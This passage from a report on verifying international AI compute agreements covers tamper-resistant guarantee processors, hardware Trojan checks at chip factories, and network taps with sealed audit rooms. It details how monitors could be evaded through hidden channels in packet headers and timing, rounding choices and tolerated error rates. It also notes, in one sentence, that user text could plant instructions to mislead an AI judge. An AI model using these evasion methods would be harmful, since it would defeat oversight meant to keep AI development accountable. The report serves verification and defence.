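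Cooling and repairs make the case harder to design. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that cools it has to pass through the case's walls without giving an intruder a way in. Engineers could probably design a case for a whole rack sooner than one for a single chip, but parts inside it will break. Using Meta's figures, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a case with 72 chips would have a failure about every 29 days. Not every failure would require a repair, and Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep working when a few break.

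### Where each design is weakest

The five test questions give different answers for the two designs.

| | Confidential computing | FlexHEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What leaves it? | Signed logs, or only a certificate | A signed statement about the job |
| Who built it, and who handled it last? | A commercial manufacturer, then the host | Makers that both states accept or supervise, then the host |
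| What must each side trust? | The AI chip's design, factory and keys | The guarantee processor, its keys and factory, and the case |
| What is the reference? | The maker's list of keys and the approved software | A list of keys, the approved software and the published chip design |
| What happens when it fails? | The record has a gap | The keys disappear, and the AI chip may stop for good |

FlexHEG's output is small, but its flexibility could make it leak more. A statement that a job took fewer than *X* operations is a threshold test, so unless the two states limited the questions in advance, the inspector could vary *X* and find the exact number by repeatedly halving the range, as with the plutonium mass.

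Enforcement makes failures more serious, because a false alarm could destroy a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely. They also suggest that the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless it installs a software update regularly, for instance every three months. This would keep its security current, but if the updates needed a rival's signature, the rival could stop the host's chips by refusing to sign. A design that only verifies would not give a rival this power.

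The case is probably flexHEG's weakest part. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four commercial devices from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under the American security standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken them, though somebody had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current cases, but they could not estimate the cost per device. That cost matters a lot for a limit on large training runs, because the host would have to open thousands of cases undetected.

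The makers also say little about how their cases work, because secrecy helps protect the cases from attack. An inspector would need that information to authenticate a case, so he or she might prefer a weaker case with a published design.

### Three routes to a chip both sides accept

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the study, proposes three ways for rival states to arrive at a common design. They could vet an existing one, develop a new one together, or combine parts from rival makers.

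Vetting would be the quickest approach. Petrie and colleagues imagine companies first installing these security systems for commercial reasons, and governments later requiring them for certain uses. If an international agreement followed, the manufacturer would share its design documents and source code, experts from the other side would question every choice, and laboratories would take some finished chips apart to compare them with the documents. But Aarne and Petrie warn that companies usually design for less determined attackers and rush products to market. They see more promise in open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security hardware.

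Even an open design can contain a deliberate weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, weakened two American encryption standards. Such a weakness should be harder to hide if both states develop a new design together, because each would have to justify its choices before the other accepted them. Aarne and Petrie think joint development may be particularly necessary for the device's protective case, since the science of physical protection is less mature than cryptography and has fewer ways to prove that a design is sound.

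The UK–Norway Initiative used this joint method for a much easier task, and took eight years to build a device that could check one isotopic ratio in the laboratory. The partners also bought their processor instead of designing one. A guarantee processor would need to run continuously and handle encryption, secure updates, an accurate clock and far more data. Petrie and Aarne would also like it to be able to repeat part of the AI chip's work.

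Britain and Norway were also allies. American and Russian experts spent about twelve years on the AVNG, even with an agreed specification. Chip designers have much larger budgets and could start from existing open designs, so developing a guarantee processor jointly might go faster. But this history gives little reason to expect two rivals to finish in a year or two.

If the two blocs cannot work together, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would stop if their outputs differed. Neither bloc would need to trust the other's processor, and other countries could trust the pair as long as they did not expect the blocs to conspire. Both blocs would still have to trust whatever compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with two nested cases, one made by each bloc. They expect the extra cost to be tolerable if, for example,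 it raised spending on security from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost.

A faulty or hostile processor could still stop the host's work by disagreeing with the other. Petrie and Aarne describe a version with three processors and a majority vote, which would prevent one processor from doing this alone. But the maker of the third processor would have the deciding vote whenever the two rivals' processors disagreed, so both rivals would have to trust that maker.

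Each bloc could also make the cases for the other's AI chips. It would want these cases to be as strong as possible, because they would restrain its rival. Aarne and Petrie reject this idea for guarantee processors, because the maker could build in a flaw that let it restrict the rival's chips.

States could combine the three routes. Aarne and Petrie think that experts can check software and a processor's logical design fairly well after the fact, so states might be able to use existing designs for those but might need a joint project for the case.

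### From the design file to the finished chip

A common design only helps if the factory follows it. Inspectors would first study the published files, which describe the circuits and the program they run. For some properties they can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets a stated requirement. The proof covers only that requirement, so inspectors also have to look for functions that are not in the requirements.

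The designers then turn the description into a layout, which shows the position of every transistor and wire. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that counts the ways an attacker at the factory could add a particular hardware Trojan to a finished layout. Before sending the files to the factory, designers can use the tool to compare layouts and choose one that is harder to alter. This leaves fewer ways to add the Trojan, but it does not show whether the factory added one.

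Aarne and Petrie propose a set of controls for the factory:

- Machines would make only the approved design, and changing it would require authorisation from an international body.
- Representatives of each major bloc would be on site, with cameras, access controls and background checks on staff.
- Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip, and chance would decide which laboratory tested which chips.
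- Chips would travel in tamper-evident packaging and go to customers at random, so that nobody could arrange to receive a particular altered batch.

Inspectors would also test a random sample, perhaps one chip in 1,000, much more thoroughly, trying unusual inputs and checking that the tamper response worked. For some of these chips, a laboratory would remove the layers one at a time, photograph each with a microscope, and compare the pictures with the approved layout. This destroys the chip but can reveal an alteration that never showed up in its behaviour.

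If the factory altered 1,000 chips, Aarne and Petrie calculate a 63 per cent chance that at least one would be in the sample, rising to 95 per cent for 3,000 altered chips. But only imaging is likely to reveal a Trojan that stays inactive during tests, and they suggest that the laboratory might image only some of the sampled chips to save money. If it imaged one in ten, the chance of imaging any of the 1,000 altered chips would fall to about 10 per cent. The chance would reach 95 per cent only if the factory altered about 30,000 chips, which is already enough for a large secret training run.

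Sampling offers little protection for model weights. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model. A single altered chip would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled.

Inspectors also have to recognise an alteration when they photograph it. They could quite easily recognise one in the 6502, the 1970s processor in the Princeton team's barrier, because its transistors are few and large. For modern chips, Baker and colleagues list automatically comparing a scanned layout with the design description as an open research problem. A guarantee processor could be much simpler than an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a regular grid of circuits that its owner configures after manufacture. The grid may make changes easier to see. The owner can also arrange the same functions in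 different ways, which would make it harder for a factory to plan a useful Trojan.

The two states could measure how well a laboratory detects Trojans by giving it some altered chips without saying which they are. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online forum discussion, suggests registering every chip in a batch, adding some with known alterations, and shuffling them all before the laboratory examines them. The organisers would commit in advance to a list of the altered chips so they could not change it afterwards.

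Suppose the laboratory detected all 20 altered chips in such a test. A laboratory with a true detection rate of 86 per cent would do that only about one time in 20, so the result would be good evidence that its rate was higher. But the result would apply only to alterations like the ones in the test. A laboratory might detect every crude alteration and miss a subtle one that a state had spent years preparing. Inspectors would also need to know how often the laboratory wrongly reported a genuine chip as altered.

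Destroying the chip can also cause disputes. According to the forum discussion, an inspector might falsely claim to have found a Trojan. A chip's identity may depend on a secret key inside it, so once the laboratory has taken the chip apart, the host could deny that it came from the registered batch. Joint examination might prevent such disputes, but in the American–British exercise of 2011, even allies disagreed about who may watch a check and who has to explain it.

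### Whether layers of checks are enough

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines the threats to a chip from design through manufacture and the available countermeasures. It concludes that no single technique provides sufficient protection, and recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. It also proposes neutral third-party verifiers and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets.

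Aarne and Petrie argue that layered safeguards could be enough even against a state. To succeed, an attacker would have to alter several machines without the overseers noticing, then interfere with the random allocation to send the altered chips to a testing laboratory it controlled. The chips would also have to escape the final sample, or the imaging would have to miss the alteration. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely difficult even for a small number of chips, and that attackers would probably find it easier to tamper with finished devices. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* likewise argues that a verifiable supply chain "is within reach", and points to existing research on its parts.

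The argument depends on the layers failing independently. As an invented example, suppose an altered chip has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each of four checks. If the checks are independent, it has about a 6 per cent chance of getting past all four. But if all four rely on the same design file, and that file contains a weakness that only one state knows about, the weakness will get past every check. A state that secretly controls both the overseers and the testing laboratory could also defeat several layers at once. Random allocation and staff from rival blocs protect better against this secret control than against a weakness in the shared design file.

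Trippel and colleagues are less optimistic about what anyone can learn from a finished chip. In 2019 they wrote that comprehensive inspection was infeasible and that attackers at a factory could evade existing checks. Advanced factories had also become so expensive to build that even states were sending their designs to outside manufacturers. A state might therefore have to rely on a factory in a rival's territory or under the rival's influence. The high cost also means that there are few advanced factories to supervise, which makes the controls that Aarne and Petrie propose more practical.

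Cankaya and colleagues use the Oxford survey to argue for avoiding shared processors altogether. They say that the survey found no single technique that gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and that chips already in use cannot be patched against the attacks it considers. This is a good reason to avoid depending on one chip where possible, but it does not rule out layering techniques, which the survey recommends.

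Layered checks therefore seem more promising for limits on large training runs than for protecting model weights. A host that wanted to hide a large run would have to compromise thousands of chips, and each one would give inspectors another chance to detect the tampering. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might also notice an operation of that size. A thief who needs only one device is much less likely to be caught, so the host would have to protect its weights in other ways, such as by limiting how fast data can leave the building.

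### Prototypes so far

The public prototypes cover separate parts of the system. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an AI chip's power use in detail. It can help identify the type of workload, but it works from outside the chip and does not control the data going in and out. At the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference, researchers presented a mechanism that destroys a chip when a sensor detects tampering. They reported that it effectively prevented unauthorised access to sensitive components and called it immediately deployable. But a state that could get past the sensor would not set it off.

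TamperSec, a company that makes cases for AI hardware, claims that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip. The claim comes from a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, and the job included designing and prototyping the tamper-detection parts. The advertisement is weak evidence that the product could already withstand tampering by a state.

An essay published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to develop the technology into a mature prototype, after which industry would complete the design. The programme would aim to show the system working in a relevant environment, but more would be needed before rival governments accepted it.

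Manufacturers would then need years to replace the chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace the others in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began active work. Even if one had started in December 2026, this would happen in the second half of 2030 at the earliest. States could act sooner by adding guarantee processors to existing machines, for example in place of their network cards, but a host might find these processors easier to disconnect from the AI chips than built-in hardware.

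## Devices that avoid a shared chip

Chips with built-in guarantee processors would take years to spread. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, seeks a system that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months. The paper recommends giving much lower priority to general-purpose chips that two rivals can both trust. Instead, each state would trust only its own processors, and both would inspect the simple optical parts that carry data between processors. The paper is a working draft, published to invite corrections.

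Cankaya considers rules that go beyond a cap on training. States might allow only approved AI models, or ban uses such as fraud and help with biological weapons. The inspector can learn little about compliance with such rules from the total amount of computation, and so needs evidence about individual jobs, down to a single answer to a single user.

### From a user's request to a verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract.

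1. The request reaches a monitored group of AI chips over a cable. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the answer leaves over the same cable.
2. The inspector's network tap receives a copy of this traffic, mixed with other users' requests, file transfers and maintenance commands. It computes a hash for each group of packets, the small parcels in which networks carry data. It has no way of telling where the answer begins or ends.
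3. The hashes leave for the inspector through an optical fibre. A glass splitter gives the host a copy of everything on that fibre. The host computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and checks that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The host stores the original data and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes cover which jobs.
5. Weeks later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, including one that covers the summary. This challenge travels over a one-way link into a sealed room inside the data centre.
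6. The host supplies the room with the data behind the hash, the model and the settings it used.
7. At least three computers in the room, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party, check that the data match the hash. They then run the model again and check the job against the rules.
8. If the computers agree, the room releases a short verdict, which may be no more than the hash itself. Both states receive a copy.

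Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a hash that covers 150 packets of one token each. If two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave one after the other, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To answer a challenge to that hash, the host has to reproduce both jobs. Putting more packets under each hash means fewer hashes to store but more work per audit, and a single hash for a month's traffic would take a month to check.

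An audit can also end without a clean verdict. If the host cannot produce data that match the hash, it fails the audit. If the data match but the re-run gives a different answer, either the host lied about the job or there was a technical fault. If the computers in the room produce different results, they release nothing and the two states have to investigate.

The host commits to its data before it knows which hashes the inspector will choose, as in the zero-knowledge warhead protocol. For as long as the host has to keep the data, the inspector can also audit old hashes again with better software. A host that disguises a forbidden job therefore has to avoid detection by future software as well as current software.

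### Glass, light and untrusted chips

The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other, with no chip or software. Cankaya expects both sides to be able to inspect it under a microscope, and wants either side to be able to unplug a splitter and send it to a laboratory at very short notice. Random selection should work better here than it did for warhead detectors. The Los Alamos procedure relies on examiners finding any alteration when they dismantle a device, and they are much more likely to notice something wrong with two glass fibres than with a processor.

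A splitter lets the host read the message but may not reveal a signal hidden in the light, for example in its exact timing or wavelength. The host therefore puts its own device on the fibre to convert the light into an electrical signal and send out fresh light on a new schedule. This device could alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the fresh signal to the inspector's tap, which compares it with the original.

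Re-running a large model quickly in the sealed room takes powerful AI chips, and the inspector's country may not make any that it fully trusts. Cankaya proposes using a small computer that the inspector trusts to pass the inputs to a fast chip that the inspector does not trust. The small computer withholds the answer the host claims to have produced, so a doctored chip cannot simply repeat it. But the host also supplies the settings for the re-run, so the inspector would need to check that nobody had hidden the answer in them.

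### The Secure Gateway Device and the joint coin flip

Every packet carries a header with delivery information, some of which the sender can choose freely. One example is the port number, which helps a computer tell its connections apart. A sender who uses port 5000 for a zero and port 5001 for a one can send a secret bit with each new connection. A thousand connections a second would carry about 10 megabytes a day. The tap hashes only the contents of the packets, so an audit would not reveal the message.

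Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to remove hidden messages. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through it. One part, called an active warden, overwrites the header fields that a sender could misuse and keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right connection. Some of the new values must be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack a connection. But if either state chose the random values, it could use them to hide messages.

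The two states therefore choose each value jointly:

1. The host's device and the inspector's device each pick a random number in secret.
2. Each commits to its number, for example by sending a hash of it.
3. Both reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's against the commitment.
4. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits are the same and 1 where they differ.

If the host picks 1011 and the inspector picks 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, and neither side can change its number after learning the other's. The numbers must be long or have random padding, because anyone could find a four-bit number by hashing all 16 possibilities. A device might also withhold its number when the result is unfavorable, so the states would have to count any withheld number as a fault. The devices prepare the values in bulk to avoid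 delaying the traffic, and the warden uses them in strict order. Both sides can watch the warden's output to confirm that it used the right values.

The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. If it did this every 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link, a host could still send up to 19 bits per batch, or 1,900 bits a second, by varying the number of packets in each batch. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. Cankaya and colleagues would fix the order and number of packets per connection, which would leave the opening and closing of connections as the main timing signal.

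Hashes can also leak information from the host to the inspector. Although nobody can reverse a hash, an inspector could hash many likely messages and look for a match. A typical model has about 200,000 possible tokens, so if a hash covered only one token in a standard wrapper, the inspector could easily find that token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip, as fast as those that mine Bitcoin, could find almost any sequence of three tokens in a month, or sequences of up to about seven if it tried only plausible text. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing a hundred packets together.

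### Where the barrier is, and who checks it

The sealed room acts as the information barrier, and the tap is a smaller one that turns secret traffic into hashes.

Certification becomes easier because the host can check every message the inspector's tap sends, so it does not have to prove that the tap is free of hidden functions. This check is possible because the same data always give the same hash, whereas radiation counts vary between measurements. Authentication also becomes easier, because the inspector supplies the equipment it relies on. A hidden switch in the host's processors no longer matters much if the result has to match one from the inspector's own processors.

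| Part | Who must trust it | How the other side protects itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitters and one-way links | Both | Both inspect them and can take them apart |
| Processor that computes the hashes | Inspector | Host recomputes every hash |
| Device that re-sends the hashes | Host | Inspector compares its input and output |
| Random-number devices | Each side trusts its own | The coin flip combines both numbers |
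| Computers in the sealed room | Each side trusts its own | Nothing leaves unless they agree |

The dispute over who handles the machine last remains, because the inspector's tap stays for years in a building the host controls. The inspector therefore needs cameras, guards and random inspections to maintain a chain of custody. Cankaya treats seals and hidden signing keys as useful extras that should never be the only defence.

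The reference for an audit is the approved model, which can be identified in the room by its hash. Re-running the model then shows whether it could have produced the recorded answer. A warhead template requires proof that the reference warhead is genuine. An audit avoids this problem because the states can decide which models to approve, although they still have to decide whether an approved model is safe.

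A broken gateway could cut off the data centre, whereas a broken tap behind a splitter would let traffic continue unrecorded. The agreement would therefore need to provide for spare devices and limit how long traffic could go unmonitored.

### What a clean set of audits proves

Suppose a proportion *p* of the traffic breaks the rules, and an audit always recognises a violation when it lands on one. The chance that *n* random audits find nothing is

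(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* of 1 per cent and 300 audits, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. So if 300 audits find no violation, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that violations make up less than about 1 per cent of the traffic. The number of audits needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. If audits detected only half the violations they sampled, the same 300 clean results would raise this limit to about 2 per cent.

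A small percentage can still be a lot of requests. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 AI chips answer about 17 billion requests a day.

| Clean audits in a day | Upper limit on violations, with 95% confidence | Requests that could still break the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 170 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 17 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5 million |

The audits protect well against a host that diverts a noticeable share of a data centre to a forbidden model, but poorly against rare, dangerous uses. If 1,000 requests a day concerned a biological weapon, 10,000 daily audits would have a 0.06 per cent chance of checking one of them each day, and about a 19 per cent chance over a year. The inspector could improve the odds by using the manifest to target suspicious jobs, but the host writes the manifest and could mislabel them.

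### Ambiguous mismatches

The table assumes that an honest host never fails an audit. Suppose, for illustration, that one audit in 1,000 fails because of a technical error. With 10,000 audits a day, there would be ten false alarms a day on average, and only about one day in 22,000 would have none. If the states treated every failure as a violation, they would quickly destroy the agreement.

If an agreement tolerates some failures, the host can hide cheating among them. Suppose the agreement allows an error rate of 0.1 per cent but the equipment's real rate is 0.05 per cent. The host could then break the rules in another 0.05 per cent of its traffic, which is 8.5 million requests a day in Cankaya's example, without exceeding the allowed rate.

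Statistics can help distinguish violations from false alarms if both sides know the real error rate. Ten false alarms a day make 300 in a month, with a standard deviation of about 17. Violations in 0.03 per cent of the traffic would raise the total to about 390, far outside that range. But the UK–Norway Initiative published no error rates even for its much simpler radiation detector, and here the host has a motive to make its equipment seem less reliable than it is.

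Repeating an audit would resolve some failures. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the sealed room, a second run should succeed. With an independent error rate of one in 1,000, two failures in a row would happen about once in 100 days. But if the host's chip made the error when it produced the original answer, the record is wrong and no re-run will match it. The inspector cannot measure the original job again, as it could a warhead, but it could examine the kind of mismatch. If one token is corrupt, the tokens after it should still be ones the approved model would produce given that error, whereas text from another model would probably differ throughout.

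False alarms can also leak secrets to the inspector. Cankaya notes that the inspector's computer could leak one bit by failing on purpose, and proposes an agreed limit on such faults. The limit would have to be strict, because a computer that could choose which ten of 10,000 daily audits to fail could leak about 111 bits a day, enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key in under three days. If the room reported only the daily number of faults, the same ten faults would leak less than four bits, but the inspector would not know which jobs to investigate.

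Cankaya responds to doubts about imperfect detection mainly by arguing that states would cheat only if they expected to remain undetected. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. A believable excuse weakens this deterrent. If audits detect a violation 95 per cent of the time but the finding holds up in only a fifth of those cases, the effective chance of punishment is 19 per cent. Cankaya therefore wants the states to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on steps for disclosure and investigation that end with a finding of either malfunction or cheating. The deterrent depends on those steps, but the draft leaves them to later political work.

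Rules about how a model is used would add another source of error. Software can reliably check whether a model is on an approved list, but somebody has to judge whether an answer helps with fraud. Cankaya suggests that AI models could make these judgments in the sealed room. A user's text might contain instructions meant to mislead the AI judge, and different judges might disagree about borderline cases. If a judge wrongly flagged one innocent answer in 1,000, those errors alone would produce the ten false alarms a day.

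### Calculations that do not repeat exactly

An honest re-run can also differ because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and AI chips divide long sums among many circuits. Very occasionally, the difference changes a token. If an inspector accepts small differences, the host can choose among several acceptable answers and hide a message in its choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token, which gives their worst-case rate of tens of megabits a second.

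Cankaya replies that the rounding is predictable. It depends on the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the host divided the job, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes constantly during inference, and the host can record it as a single whole number. A computer in the sealed room can then imitate the original order of the sums, even on different hardware. Cankaya reports doing this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, though the software is still slow. Cankaya and colleagues also cite software released by the Chinese company DeepSeek that makes a large model's results repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

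These results make it plausible that a re-run could exactly reproduce the model's answers. But a data centre also sends out temperature readings, error reports and maintenance data that no re-run can reproduce. Cankaya asks readers how much of this traffic a host could realistically eliminate. Whatever remains would need a strict limit.

Cankaya's fallback is a mathematical proof that the host ran the declared model, which would let the inspector check a job without any of the inspector's devices reading the data. Such proofs take a lot of computation. By Cankaya's account, one system took 803 seconds on a single AI chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Proving only a sample makes this more practical, since 100 such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. But the proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet found an efficient way to reproduce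 an AI chip's rounding in them.

### Ways around the tap

The taps are useful only if the host has no other way to communicate with its chips. The host could try radio signals, sound or small changes in the electricity supply. Cankaya would surround the chips with shielding, filters and devices that transmit noise, and let inspectors monitor the cables and everyone who enters. These measures are meant to keep hidden channels below about a kilobit a second. At that rate, sending out a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years.

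The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because the inspector's own computers handle the host's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter. It might contain only three racks of computers, so guarding it is more practical than guarding the whole building to the same standard. Cankaya admits that either state could secretly practise attacks on a replica of the system. Practice would make a first attempt more likely to succeed, which weakens the argument that a cheat must be lucky every time.

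Training is harder to monitor than inference. A few hundred chips can serve users as a self-contained group, so the states can monitor inference by tapping the cable that leaves the group. A large training run connects many more chips, so the states must either put one boundary around the whole cluster or tap the internal links, which carry much more data. Without internal taps, a host could train a forbidden model inside the boundary. The gateway would make it difficult to get the weights out, but the host could still run the model inside and send out short, valuable results.

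Cankaya has two partial replies. Internal taps could record random samples of the traffic instead of all of it. The inspector could also fill the chips' memory with random data and ask for parts of it back, which would show that no room was left for a hidden model. The memory check would interrupt work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it included the storage drives. Re-running a sample of the training is possible in principle. In an invented example, a training step that takes 10,000 chips ten seconds would take 72 similar chips about 23 minutes, provided the model fitted in their memory.

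None of this helps with a data centre the host has not declared. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not cover this case, so the two states would still need chip tracking, intelligence and whistleblowers.

### Costs and prototypes

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price. Optical taps on the internal links would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. Copper links are harder to tap, because the splitter in an optical tap works only on light. They would need new hardware, which would take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

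Storage also seems affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second and send 200 bytes of data per token. A year of this traffic would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes, which would cost about €22.5 million, or less than 1 per cent of the price of the data centre. Compression and less wasteful packaging of the data could greatly reduce the storage needed. Cankaya and colleagues want the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, as much as the monitored hardware. The estimates for taps and storage do not show that it would meet this target, because they leave out the guards, the shielding and the sealed room.

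Many of the parts for the Secure Gateway Device already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built a fast active warden from a programmable network switch. The researchers assume that one party trusts the warden, but the Secure Gateway Device has to work between two parties that distrust each other. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their design, at about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre is about 2,500 times faster. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, with one server to answer requests, one gateway and one server for checking.

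*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, reports tests of one component on real hardware. The company sent traffic over a 400-gigabit link to a server with a 32-core processor and measured whether the server could hash every packet. Two methods, AES-128-GMAC and SipHash, kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but no method did with packets of 512 bytes or less. Cankaya and colleagues expect packets of about 200 bytes when a chatbot sends its answer one token at a time, though a host could combine tokens into larger packets. A server on every link would also take up a lot of space.

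The two successful methods suit the design poorly because both use a secret key. Amodo Design sees the key as an advantage because only the inspector's device could then produce a valid record. But the host would need the key to recompute the hashes and check that the tap was leaking nothing. A host that had the key might be able to construct two different messages with the same hash, which neither method is designed to prevent. The ordinary hash in the tests, BLAKE3, needs no key, but it kept up with the traffic only when packets were 9,000 bytes.

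Cankaya and colleagues would use SHA-3, another hash without a key, on an FPGA. They estimate that a mid-range chip costing about $4,000 could handle 410 gigabits a second using 13 per cent of its circuits. Amodo Design plans to try FPGAs next. Its tests measured speed and did not include splitters or a second party checking the output. They therefore did not test the design's central idea, that two rivals can each rely on their own processors.
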